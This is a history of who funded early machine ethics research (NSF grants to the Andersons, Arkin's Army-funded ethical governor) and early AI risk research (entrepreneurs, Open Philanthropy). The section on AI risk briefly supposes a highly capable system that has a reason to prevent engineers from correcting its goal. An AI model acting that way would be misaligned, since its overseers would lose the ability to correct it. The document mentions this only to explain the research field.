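# Who paid for early machine ethics and early AI risk research

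## Two research communities and the kinds of money that paid for them

Machine ethics and AI risk research study how machines with artificial intelligence (AI) ought to behave and how they might do harm. Both fields took shape in the early 2000s, but their money came from different sources. Government science and military agencies, mostly American, paid for much of machine ethics in its first decade. Technology entrepreneurs paid for most of the early work on AI risk, and were later joined by funders tied to effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good with limited money and time. Whether this difference in funding affected what researchers in each field studied, and how outsiders regarded them, depends largely on the terms that came with the money.

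### What each field wanted

Machine ethics is research on giving machines the ability to reason and act by moral principles. *Machine Ethics*, a collection edited by Anderson and Anderson, distinguishes it from ethics for people who use machines, which leaves the human responsible for good conduct. Machine ethicists want the machine itself to work out what it should do. Most early researchers wanted a machine that holds explicit ethical principles, applies them to cases its designers did not foresee, and can cite them to justify its actions. This is harder than building in limits that prevent bad behavior.

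Suppose a robot in a care home reminds a resident to take a medicine, and the resident refuses. Should the robot accept the refusal, try again in an hour, or tell a nurse? The resident's wishes matter, but a missed dose may do harm, and how much depends on the drug. This is a typical question for the field. *Robot Be Good*, by Anderson and Anderson, makes the general point that robots built to assist the elderly may face ethical dilemmas in ordinary situations.

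Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, were publishing on machine ethics by 2004. They helped organise the first international symposium on it in 2005, the year their grant from the US National Science Foundation began. *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007), their report on the symposium, still called the field "newly emerging".

AI risk researchers ask how AI far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, and how to prevent it. Nobody had built such AI when the field began in about 2000, with the opening of its first dedicated organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A typical question is how to build a system that would not prevent engineers from correcting its goal. Suppose engineers give a goal to a system that plans much better than they do, and afterwards notice that they described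 the goal badly. A correction would stop the system from reaching the goal it already has, so the system has a reason to prevent one. The later, mainly technical form of this work, on making AI systems pursue what people intend, is called alignment research.

The two fields overlap a little. Early machine ethicists also gave the public's fear of autonomous machines as one of their reasons for the work, and both groups wanted to put something like values into software. But a machine ethicist could test ideas on a small program in a narrow setting such as a hospital ward, while an AI risk researcher in 2000 had nothing comparable to test. That difference probably mattered when they asked for money.

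### Who decides, and what the recipient owes

Civilian science agencies spend public money on research they select for its scientific merit. The main one for American computer scientists is the National Science Foundation (NSF). According to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005), NSF supplied 75 per cent of federal basic research money in computer science and mathematics in 2001, and the Defense Department supplied 17 per cent.

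A researcher who wants NSF money writes a proposal, often in answer to a solicitation, a published call describing the research the agency wants. A programme officer, the employee who handles grants in that area, sends the proposal to outside experts, usually at least three, according to NSF's *Merit Review* page in 2009. Applicants may suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid. The programme officer then recommends an award or a refusal, a division director normally gives the final scientific approval, and a grants officer checks the business side and issues the award. NSF now sends applicants the reviews, with the reviewers' names removed, whether or not they win. The researcher promises to carry out the proposed project within a set budget and period, but not that it will succeed, and submits reports each year and at the end. Getting more money after that normally requires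 a new proposal.

The Navy, the Army and the Air Force each have a research office that also awards grants to universities. Their programme officers generally have more personal say than their NSF counterparts. A National Research Council committee approved of this, calling experienced and empowered programme managers the key to running basic research well. A recipient's obligations depend on the budget category, which the Defense Department labels 6.1 for basic research and 6.2 for applied research. According to the committee, researchers with 6.1 money should be free to publish, to change direction when they find something, and to report in little detail. Sponsors of 6.2 work are more likely to want review before publication, frequent reports, specific findings and limits on foreign staff. The obligations also depend on the legal form, since a contract typically requires a researcher to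 deliver something stated in advance, whereas a grant supports an inquiry. Both run for a fixed term. The committee noted that when budgets shrink, the offices fund ongoing work first and have little left for newcomers.

Researchers were less aware of these categories than the rules suggest. The committee spoke with about 140 programme managers and researchers and found that many at universities did not know whether 6.1 or 6.2 money was funding them.

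An individual donor needs nobody's approval to give. Donors may attach conditions to a large gift, but an ordinary gift obliges the charity only to pursue its stated purpose. An American charity files a public tax return, and any other news the donor gets is whatever the charity chooses to send. The money ends when the donor loses interest, runs out of money, or dies. Individual donors rely on trust where other funders use review panels. The North Carolina Community Foundation's *What do we mean by general operating support?*, written for donors, notes that many already give unrestricted money to charities they have come to trust over years.

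Foundations vary more than the other three. The one that matters most to AI risk research is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a staff member usually finds the grantee and spends one to three months investigating. Senior leadership then decides, and a partner body such as the Good Ventures Foundation does a legal check and pays the grant. According to an earlier version of the page, Open Philanthropy had no standard application and rarely requested a formal proposal, and an investigation generally began with an hour's conversation. By default, grantees don't have to write reports. The investigator checks in, commonly every six months, and investigates again near the end of the grant if a renewal is possible. Both versions of the page describe practice in 2023 or later, so details may have differed before 2020.

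The general approach was in place by then, however. Karnofsky (2017) set it out in *Projects, People and Processes*, when he was one of the two people who signed off on Open Philanthropy's grants. He described three methods open to a wealthy donor or a board. It can judge each project itself, defer to people it trusts, or set up a formal procedure with criteria and a panel, as government science agencies often do. He thought that procedures suit a funder anxious not to look unfair or back poor work, but that they are slow and rigid. Relying on trusted people makes better use of expertise but leaves room for decisions based on relationships rather than merit.

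Open Philanthropy tended to base its grants on its judgement of people. Karnofsky described an experimental rule for a programme officer's portfolio. He and his colleague Cari Tuna wanted to understand, and be excited by, at least half of it, and to see how another 40 per cent might look exciting with more context. They would defer entirely to the officer on the last tenth. An unusual idea could therefore get money without a panel agreeing on it. Karnofsky was defending his own method, though he admitted that he knew no quick and reliable way of judging people.

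### Project grants and general support

A project grant pays for a stated piece of work over a stated period, while general support is money an organisation may spend as it sees fit. The Charles Stewart Mott Foundation's *Types of Support* defines the two similarly. The foundation offers both but has no part in this history.

Project grants and general support come with different rules for applications, reports and unspent money. The Mott Foundation's *Project Support Grants* rules require applicants to document the organisation and the project, while its *General Purposes Grants* rules require documents about the organisation. According to the foundation's *Reports FAQs*, a project grantee reports progress towards the project's goals and accounts for spending line by line against the approved budget, while a recipient of general support sends a summary of its main activities and its ordinary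 financial statements. A project grantee must also refund any unspent money. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* sets a similar refund rule for restricted grants, though an extension is possible, and exempts general support.

So a funder that gives general support judges an organisation, while one that gives a project grant also judges a plan. Funders do not always keep to this distinction. Philea's *The Cycle of Unrestricted Funding*, a guide for European foundations, warns them against reintroducing project oversight through detailed reporting demands or informal restrictions on grants that are meant to be unrestricted.

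### Why armed forces pay for basic research

The U.S. Navy's practice of paying academics, including philosophers, goes back to 1946, when Congress passed *An Act To establish an Office of Naval Research* (1946). The act created the office to promote research for "the maintenance of future naval power, and the preservation of national security", and allowed it to make contracts with educational institutions. The office's *Naval Research Reviews* (1986) described it as the first permanent federal agency to fund basic research by civilians; NSF followed in 1950.

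Universities became the main recipients of such money. The National Research Council put their share of defence basic research funds at about 60 per cent in 2005. *Enhancing National Security and Protecting the Homeland* (2025), an advocacy leaflet from The Science Coalition, puts it at nearly half.

The Defense Science Board (2012), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, gave four reasons for funding basic research. The research produces discoveries that lead to later technology. The money attracts creative people to fields the department cares about and trains students in them. It also maintains a community of American experts who follow research worldwide and are available when a rival does something unexpected. The board complained that the department put far more weight on discovery than on the other three.

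One of its examples was the Kalman filter, a set of equations for estimating the state of a moving system from noisy measurements. R. E. Kalman published the paper behind it in 1960 with Air Force support. Engineers were slow to adopt the filter, but it is now used in weather forecasting as well as in military systems. The example shows why an armed service might pay for mathematics without a particular weapon in mind, though a board making the case for basic research will naturally pick its successes.

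By the time machine ethicists were looking for money, the US military was less willing to wait for research to produce results. In 2005 the National Research Council found that the Department of Defense was moving basic research towards near-term needs and away from open-ended exploration. Senior leaders at the Office of Naval Research told the council's committee that "much if not all" of their basic research would pass into applied programmes.

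### Effective altruism and GiveWell

MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) describes effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given resources, and then trying to do it. Supporters of the social movement around this idea apply it to their donations and careers. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* lists questions ranging from how charities compare per dollar to what the greatest threats to humanity are and how to prevent them. AI risk entered the movement through questions about such threats.

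GiveWell, founded in 2007, evaluates charities, mainly in global health, and publishes recommendations for donors who want strong evidence that their money helps. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Open Philanthropy's *Press Kit*, it began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became independent in 2017.

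GiveWell and Open Philanthropy came to accept different standards of proof. GiveWell looked for evidence such as trials of bed nets. A funder who insisted on that kind of evidence would never have paid for AI risk research, because nobody can run a trial on preventing a catastrophe that has not happened. Open Philanthropy adopted what Karnofsky called "hits-based giving", accepting that many grants would achieve little for the sake of a few that would achieve a great deal.

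### Steering and selection

A funder steers researchers when it causes them to work on something they would not otherwise have worked on, and selects them when it chooses among those who already hold the views or do the work it favours.

Funding can steer researchers toward a new subject, or it can select researchers who already work on that subject and help them do more. Suppose a computer scientist writes software for warehouse robots, and her grant is about to expire when a navy office publishes a solicitation for robots that can recognise an unlawful order. She reads some military law, wins an award and spends three years on orders. The navy's money steered her, because she would have stayed with warehouses without the solicitation. Now suppose a philosopher has written about superhuman AI for ten years in the evenings, after teaching. A foundation officer reads his papers, agrees with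 them, and pays for him to give up the teaching. The foundation selected him for work he was already doing, and he now writes more on the same subject.

The paperwork in the two cases would look much the same: a funder with a published interest, a grant in that area, and papers on the topic that acknowledge the funder. The cases differ in what each researcher would have done without the money, which a grant file does not record. Some evidence comes from what people published before the solicitation, whether rejected applicants carried on regardless, and whether the winners dropped the subject once the grant was over. Researchers' own testimony helps less, since few of them like to say that they chose a topic for the money.

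Funders' stated aims suggest both steering and selection, but they don't show whether either happened. The Defense Science Board wanted to steer researchers by attracting creative people to fields of military interest. Karnofsky's ideal was to find people who "make decisions as we would", given more expertise and time, which is close to a definition of selection. The National Research Council provides a little evidence on outcomes. Its committee heard that younger academics who could not get started on defence research turned to other subjects. If so, funding does influence what people work on, at least early in a career. But this account came from university research managers worried about shrinking support, and the committee had no statistics to check it against.

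Two complications make the distinction harder to apply. A researcher may redescribe existing work in the language of a solicitation and then carry on as before. This can look like steering even though the research hasn't changed. Selection can also change a field without changing anyone's mind. If ten people each study a different question and a funder supports two of them, the other eight may leave for paid work elsewhere, leaving only two questions under study after a few years.

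The type of grant affects how much a funder can steer the work. With a project grant, the funder can set goals, specify a budget and threaten to ask for its money back. With general support, it can mainly decide whether to give again, but that can be enough to steer an organisation with one large donor. Staff may adjust their plans to fit what they guess the donor wants, even if the donor never asked them to.

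## The National Science Foundation grant for machine ethics, 2005–2006

In November 2004 the National Science Foundation awarded $110,631 to Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Chris Armen to write programs that reason about ethics. According to NSF's record of award 0500133, *SGER: Towards Machine Ethics*, the grant ran from January 2005 to December 2006, the recipient was the University of Hartford in Connecticut, and the programme officer was Ephraim Glinert. The applicants wrote in their abstract that people had worried about the subject since the start of the twentieth century, but it had "seen little serious scientific effort".

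### A grant without outside reviewers

The award was a Small Grant for Exploratory Research, or SGER. NSF introduced these grants in 1989 after complaints that its outside reviewers were too conservative, according to Seiken's *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*. The Scientist's *New NSF Program Supports Exploratory Research* gives the example of Richard Condit, a forest biologist. NSF told him he had a great idea but turned him down because he couldn't prove his approach would work. The first SGERs paid up to $50,000 for one year. NSF's *Grant Proposal Guide* (2003) raised the limit from $100,000 to $200,000 for proposals submitted from October 2003, so a grant as large as Hartford's had only recently become possible.

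Applicants wrote two to five pages explaining why their research was exploratory and risky, and NSF strongly encouraged them to contact a programme officer first. No outside experts took part in the decision. NSF's guide, issued in September 2004, two months before the Hartford award, provides for "internal NSF merit review only". An SGER normally lasted one year and could last at most two, apart from a few six-month extensions. Researchers who wanted more money after that had to submit an ordinary proposal for full review.

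So NSF staff, presumably Glinert above all, decided that machine ethics was worth funding without asking outside reviewers. This probably helped the applicants. SRI International's *Survey of SGER Principal Investigators*, a questionnaire drawn up for NSF in 2008, listed possible reasons for choosing an SGER. One was that the idea crossed disciplinary lines and few reviewers were qualified to judge it, which seems true of a proposal to combine moral philosophy with machine learning. But the award is weak evidence of what other computer scientists thought of machine ethics in 2004, because NSF didn't consult them. SGERs weren't rare, either. 3,778 investigators received at least one between 1990 and 2007, according to NSF's *Descriptive and Exploratory Study of the National Science Foundation's Small Grants*.

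### What the researchers promised and what they produced

The applicants promised two prototype programs, a position paper answering objections to machine ethics, a website, and a symposium under the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They produced something for each item.

The symposium took place in autumn 2005, as planned. The three grant holders were its co-chairs, and the program included papers on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the ethical status of autonomous robots, and the "Utilibot", a mobile robot based on utilitarianism (AAAI, 2005). The website was running by the time the Andersons published their report on the meeting, in which they said the NSF award had partly supported their work. The position paper is probably the article on creating an ethical agent that Anderson and Anderson published in *AI Magazine* in winter 2007, a year after the grant ended.

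Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted an early paper on AI risk, "The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines". The organisers rejected it but invited him to present a poster and a short abstract. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard blamed poor reviewing. He also complained that all but one of the papers on implementation relied on logic, and that nobody had considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The complaint about logic is overstated, since the grant holders' own paper described programs that work by arithmetic. Hibbard's account alone doesn't establish whether the organisers objected to the subject or to the paper itself.

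The applicants had promised one program that "incorporates an ethical dimension to its advantage" and another that learns the weights of competing duties. They built W.D., which learns those weights as promised, and Jeremy, which matches the proposal less closely. Jeremy is a calculator for a single ethical theory, whereas the abstract suggests a system that does some other job better because it takes ethics into account.

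### Jeremy

Jeremy takes its name from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, and implements hedonistic act utilitarianism. On this theory the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everybody equally. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain the procedure. The user describes each possible action and names the people it affects. For each person, the user chooses one of five amounts, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three likelihoods. The program turns the amounts into 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It then calculates

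score of an action = sum, over everyone affected, of (amount × likelihood)

and recommends the action with the highest score, or several actions if they tie. Bentham counted the duration of a pleasure separately from its intensity. Jeremy asks for only one amount, so the user has to allow for duration when choosing it.

Suppose three patients share a hospital room and a nurse must decide whether to switch off the television at ten o'clock. Ann badly wants to see the end of a film. Ben would like to sleep. Carl is already asleep and probably won't wake, but would be very unhappy if he did.

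| | Leave it on | Switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Ben | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Carl | −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0 |

Jeremy would recommend leaving the television on. But if the nurse thinks Carl is "somewhat likely" to wake, his entry in the first column becomes −2 × 0.5 = −1, the total falls to −0.2, and Jeremy recommends switching the television off. The recommendation therefore depends on the nurse's rough guess about Carl.

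Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person given the same data, because it calculates strictly and impartially. But they didn't think anyone should follow it. Like most ethicists, they objected that it can permit violations of individual rights, such as killing one person to save five, whenever doing so produces a higher total.

### W.D.

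The other prototype implements the theory of W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher who thought that no single principle covers all of ethics. Ross listed seven prima facie duties, which bind unless a stronger duty overrides them: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, justice, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. He gave no method beyond intuition for settling conflicts between them. Anderson and colleagues objected that relying on intuition would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing.

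W.D. was meant to supply the missing method. It scores how far an action satisfies or violates each duty, multiplies each score by that duty's weight, and adds up the results. It learns the weights from cases in which a person supplies the right answer.

For example, suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for lunch and on the way passes a stranger whose car has broken down. Going to lunch scores +1 for promise-keeping and −1 for doing good, while stopping to help scores −1 and +1. If both duties have a weight of 1, each action totals 0 and the program can't choose. An ethicist says that he should stop. If the program then raises the weight of doing good to 1.5, lunch totals −0.5 and stopping totals 0.5, which matches the ethicist's answer. But the program must use the same weights in every other case, including those where a promise matters a great deal.

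By 2006 the team had decided that simple weights couldn't express how duties relate to one another. Two of the training cases for their next program, MedEthEx, show why.

### MedEthEx

MedEthEx advises health workers only on whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The decision involves the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy.

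In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and will probably die without it. Anderson and colleagues held that the health worker should accept his decision rather than try again to change his mind, because he made it freely and with understanding. On their scales, accepting scores 4 points worse than trying again on both harm and good, but 3 points better on autonomy. In another case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. Here they held that the health worker should try again, which scores 2 points better than accepting on both harm and good, but 2 points worse on autonomy.

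Let *h*, *g* and *a* be the positive weights of avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. To get the religious patient right, a program needs 3*a* > 4(*h* + *g*), so *a* must be greater than *h* + *g*. To get the cancer patient right, it needs 2(*h* + *g*) > 2*a*, so *a* must be less than *h* + *g*. No weights satisfy both conditions, however many examples the program is given. The ethicists were treating a fully autonomous refusal as ruling out further persuasion, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

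MedEthEx therefore learns rules through inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that cover every correct example and no incorrect one. The team gave the program four cases with the right answers, and the same four with the answers reversed as examples of mistakes. Each rule it learned sets minimum differences between two actions' scores, and an action is preferable if it meets any of the rules. Under one rule, an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 point better on harm and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy. Trying again with the cancer patient meets this rule. Trying again with the religious patient scores 3 points worse on autonomy, so it fails the rule no matter how much harm it would prevent, and it fails the other rules as well.

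Under the rules, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The team's scales allow only 18 cases of this dilemma, and the rules learned from four of them also covered the other 14. Anderson and colleagues took this as evidence that machines can help people codify ethical principles.

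The result was real but small. The right answers came from a book by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist, so the program extended the views of a few people. The team had also chosen medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than elsewhere. A health worker using MedEthEx still had to supply the facts about whether a refusal was fully autonomous, which may be the hardest part of the problem. The program's designers planned an interface that would help with questions.

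### Elder care and the later awards

The Andersons next applied this approach to elder care. EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare", reminds a patient to take a medicine and decides when a refusal is serious enough to report to an overseer. They also programmed a robot to behave ethically. *The Ethical Robot*, a UConn Today story from Susan Anderson's university, presented it as the first of its kind. GenEth is more general. It builds up its description of a dilemma from the cases ethicists give it and learns a principle at the same time, whereas MedEthEx's designers had chosen its duties and scales by hand.

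NSF almost certainly paid for part of MedEthEx, since the team built it while the 2005 award was running. The agency also supported GenEth through *EAGER: A General Ethical Dilemma Analyzer*, a $76,243 award to Hartford that ran from September 2011 to May 2015. The main GenEth paper is also subtitled "A General Ethical Dilemma Analyzer". EAGER grants had replaced SGERs for exploratory work in 2009. The funding of EthEl, which dates from between the two awards, is uncertain. The Andersons had university posts and may not have needed a grant to build a small prototype.

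A further exploratory award from NSF to Hartford, number 1449155, paid for work on an elder-care robot, first in simulation and then in a laboratory. The robot was to rank its possible actions by a principle drawn from cases on which ethicists agree, a method Anderson and Anderson had proposed in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*. Glinert was the programme officer, as he had been in 2004 and 2011, so one official oversaw NSF's support for machine ethics at Hartford for about a decade.

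There is little sign that he steered the Andersons. They and Armen had presented a paper, "Towards Machine Ethics", at an AAAI workshop in the summer of 2004, months before the award, and Michael Anderson later dated the idea to the turn of the century. NSF had published no call for machine ethics proposals. It seems to have funded an idea they already had, although the money may still have affected how much they did and how soon. SRI's questionnaire asked SGER recipients whether they would have done the same research without the award, or done it much later, but SRI promised to keep individual answers confidential.

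### Civilian money in Europe

The European Union also paid for work on robots and ethics in these years. According to CORDIS, its public database of research projects, the EU funded ETHICBOTS, a project coordinated from Naples, through a 2004 call on science and society. The project brought together roboticists, philosophers, psychologists and others to identify ethical problems in combining people with machines, from software agents to bionic implants. They planned workshops, training, and advice to European and national institutions. ETHICBOTS was not machine ethics in the Andersons' sense, because none of this work required a machine to reason about ethics. Its list of problems did include responsibility for military uses of robots, and the US Army began paying the roboticist Ronald Arkin to work on that subject in 2006.

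## The Army contract for an ethical governor, 2006–2009

Ronald Arkin, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had built robots with military money for much of his career before he asked the Army to fund work on ethics. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014) lists the Navy, several Army bodies and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency among his past sponsors. He raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting on future research, where the military's heavy investment in robotics was a main topic. The response surprised him. "I wasn't laughed out of the room," he told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

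The Army Research Office accepted Arkin's proposal in 2006. Communications of the ACM puts the award at $300,000 over three years, while an October 2007 HistoryNet interview gives $290,000. Either sum is more than twice what NSF had given the Hartford group. But Arkin said the award was far smaller than any of his earlier defence grants, and suggested that it "may reflect the level of enthusiasm" for the subject in the Defense Department. The Army's main project for new technology at the time, Future Combat Systems, had a price of $127 billion.

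Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army, wrote that the money supported three graduate students at half time, an undergraduate for less than that, and a tenth of his own time. He called the award a contract, but the Defense Department usually uses the "1" in its number, W911NF-06-1-0252, to mark a grant. The budget code on the report's cover form appears to be the one for basic research, whose recipients should be free to publish. Arkin reported a journal article, six conference papers, a book and 26 talks.

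He planned to spend the first year asking people what they thought of lethal robots, the second designing a system to restrain such robots, and the third building and testing a prototype. The idea seems to have been his own, just as machine ethics had been the Andersons' own idea. He told HistoryNet that he had helped create the technology as a young roboticist and had to bear some responsibility for it.

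### The opinion survey

*Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) described an online survey meant to "understand, define, and shape expectations regarding battlefield robotics". Lilia Moshkina was one of the graduate students on the project. She and Arkin asked about a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including whether to kill. They randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of the survey, which had these three in opposite orders.

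They advertised through robotics newsletters and conferences, online discussion groups and magazine articles. They also wrote to 268 politicians in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. In all, 517 people responded, and 430 gave answers complete enough to use. Of these, 234 had done robotics research, 127 had military experience and 69 had policymaking experience, with some people in more than one group. The remaining 116 were counted as the general public.

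The sample was not representative, because the respondents had volunteered, more than half were roboticists, and only 11 per cent were women. Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged the problem and ran statistical tests only on the roboticists. Of the people who gave unusable answers, 43 per cent had stopped at the first questions about when lethal robots would be acceptable. Moshkina and Arkin suspected that the subject made these people uncomfortable, in which case the results may understate opposition.

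The table gives the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed that each kind of fighter was acceptable, averaged over several roles and situations.

| | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military roles, such as sentry or prison guard | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Taking human life in open warfare or covert operations | 68% | 56% | 33% |

Arkin wrote in the final report that 56 per cent of respondents rejected killing by an autonomous robot, even on the survey's assumption that the robots would follow the same laws of war as soldiers. While 85 per cent would accept an autonomous robot for reconnaissance, only 30 per cent would accept one for crowd control.

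Overall, 59 per cent of respondents said a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order from a human commander. The figure was 49 per cent among policymakers and 66 per cent among the general public. Moshkina and Arkin inferred that people may care more about a robot behaving ethically than about keeping it under human control. That seems too strong, because someone who distrusts armed robots could favour a right of refusal as an extra safeguard, and 66 per cent of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers do.

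The survey also found that about 69 per cent of respondents thought robots would make wars easier to start. If an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 77 per cent would hold senior military authorities responsible to a significant degree, 71 per cent the robot's designer and 41 per cent the robot itself. By the end of 2007, Arkin knew that most respondents, many of them roboticists, opposed the kind of killing that his system was supposed to keep within the law.

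### How the governor works

Arkin took his rules from existing documents written by lawyers and commanders, whereas MedEthEx had learned its rules from ethicists' judgements about cases. When HistoryNet asked him who determined the moral parameters, he answered, "The Army and international treaties."

The laws of war, which include treaties such as the Geneva Conventions, limit whom and what an armed force may attack. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders about when its members may or must use force in a particular operation. Arkin and his students turned both into short logical statements that a program could check.

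The ethical governor is a program that sits between a robot's controller, which proposes actions, and the motors and weapons that carry them out. It examines any lethal action before the weapons can carry it out. Arkin named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe limits. The program's rules either forbid force or require it, as these examples from the tests show.

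| Rule | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Do not attack cultural property, such as religious buildings and historic monuments | Laws of war | Forbids force |
| Do not attack civilian hospitals | Laws of war | Forbids force |
| Do not engage the enemy outside the mission's boundaries | Rules of engagement | Forbids force |
| Engage enemy convoys | Rules of engagement | Requires force |

In the design, prohibitions from the laws of war stay in the robot's long-term memory, and nobody can change them without a second person's consent. Rules of engagement go into a short-term memory for each mission. Before the governor considers any target, a human must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. After that, the test is

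force allowed = target identified with enough certainty AND no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies AND expected collateral damage is acceptable

The obligation makes the test stricter than the law. For example, if a robot comes across a lone enemy truck in a desert, attacking it may be lawful, but the governor will block the shot unless the mission's orders require attacks on trucks.

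The prototype allowed more collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, when the target was more important. It graded military necessity from 1 to 5 and tolerated no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. Arkin's team made these values up for the demonstration.

### A convoy beside a hospital

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's simulation software. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft hunts enemy forces inside two designated zones. It finds a small convoy with a hospital nearby to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The controller proposes an attack, because the team had set it to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have something to restrain.

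The governor first checks the prohibitions. The convoy is inside a permitted zone and is not itself a hospital or a monument, so none applies. It then looks for an obligation and finds the order to engage enemy convoys. The remaining decision is which weapon to use and where to release it. The mission has a necessity of 2, which allows only a little collateral damage.

The program begins with the most effective weapon on board, a 500-pound bomb with an assumed 90 per cent effectiveness against a small convoy. It tries different release points and estimates the damage from each. Some would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. Others would damage the apartment building and kill too many people for such a minor target. It eventually finds a point that spares both buildings, and the governor permits the strike, although no point spares everyone and the people in the taxi may die.

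The taxi example shows how much depends on choices that the laws of war do not settle. The program moves to a weaker weapon only if it can find no acceptable release point for a stronger one, so once the bomb had passed, it did not test the aircraft's Hellfire missiles. On the team's invented figures, a Hellfire endangered civilians within 20 feet of the impact, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, but was only 20 per cent effective against the convoy. A conscientious officer might have accepted the worse odds to save the people in the taxi, but the programmers had settled that choice when they decided the order of the search.

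In another test, the aircraft finds enemy troops at a funeral in a cemetery. Because the program treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark, a prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack. The scenario resembles a real case from 2006, when American forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

### Overrides and "guilt"

The responsibility advisor is the part of the system that deals with the human operator. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the operator can stop the robot from firing at any time. The operator can also override the robot's refusal to attack, but only after the advisor explains the refusal and two people approve the use of the weapon. The system also sends a message to military lawyers, who can review the decision afterwards. Arkin hoped this would discourage illegal attacks.

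The ethical adaptor changes the robot's behaviour after something has gone wrong. It keeps a number that Arkin called guilt, which rises whenever a human reports an ethical violation. When the number passes a set limit, the robot can no longer fire.

### The dispute with Noel Sharkey and others

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, made the fullest case against Arkin's project in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He wanted an international ban on robots that choose human targets for themselves, and he thought Arkin's work stood in the way.

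Sharkey's technical objection was that the governor depends on information that no robot could supply. It can apply a rule about civilians only after another system has identified them. Cameras and heat sensors may show that something is a person, but he argued that they cannot reliably show whether that person is wounded, surrendering or a bystander. The laws of war also do not define a civilian in terms a programmer could code, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines one only as somebody who is not a combatant.

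Arkin and his students had said that they were assuming accurate identification of targets. Five years after the contract ended, Arkin still listed as open research questions how to tell combatants from civilians and how to recognise when an enemy has surrendered or been wounded. The simulation gave the aircraft the convoy's identity. The tests therefore show that the program can follow its rules when it has correct information, which is useful but the easier part of the problem.

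Sharkey also divided proportionality into an easy problem, choosing the weapon and aim that do least harm, and a hard one, deciding whether a military advantage justifies any civilian deaths at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem, but he thought only a responsible commander could decide the hard one. The convoy test partly supports him, because the governor doesn't calculate the convoy's military importance. It starts with a number for that importance and looks up the permitted damage in a table. Sharkey went too far when he wrote that the system had no inference engine, since the prototype contained a simple logic interpreter.

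Sharkey also objected to calling the adaptor's number "guilt". The adaptor disables a weapon when the number reaches a set level, much as a thermostat turns off the heating at a set temperature, and nobody calls a thermostat ethical. He suggested the name "weapons disabler" instead. He feared that politicians and generals who heard of robots with guilt and compassion would believe that engineers were about to solve the moral problem, and would see less need for a ban.

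There is some evidence for this fear. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two legal scholars who opposed a ban, cited Arkin's work as an ambitious attempt to program the rules on civilians and proportionality. Sharkey replied that Arkin had discussed both rules without doing research on either. This criticism is harsh about proportionality, given the weapon search, but fair about identifying civilians. Anderson and Waxman might well have opposed a ban anyway, so their citation doesn't show whether Arkin's work persuaded anybody.

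Other critics shared Sharkey's concern. Fleischman (2015), in *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, called research on ethical governors immoral and an "ethical smoke-screen" for developing the weapons, and urged engineers to refuse to take part. The philosopher Robert Sparrow worried more about responsibility. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he recalled noticing how much robotics research the military funded and fearing that nobody would be answerable for deaths that robots caused. The responsibility advisor partly addresses this worry by recording who approved a mission or an override, but it does not settle who is to blame when a robot follows its rules and misidentifies its target.

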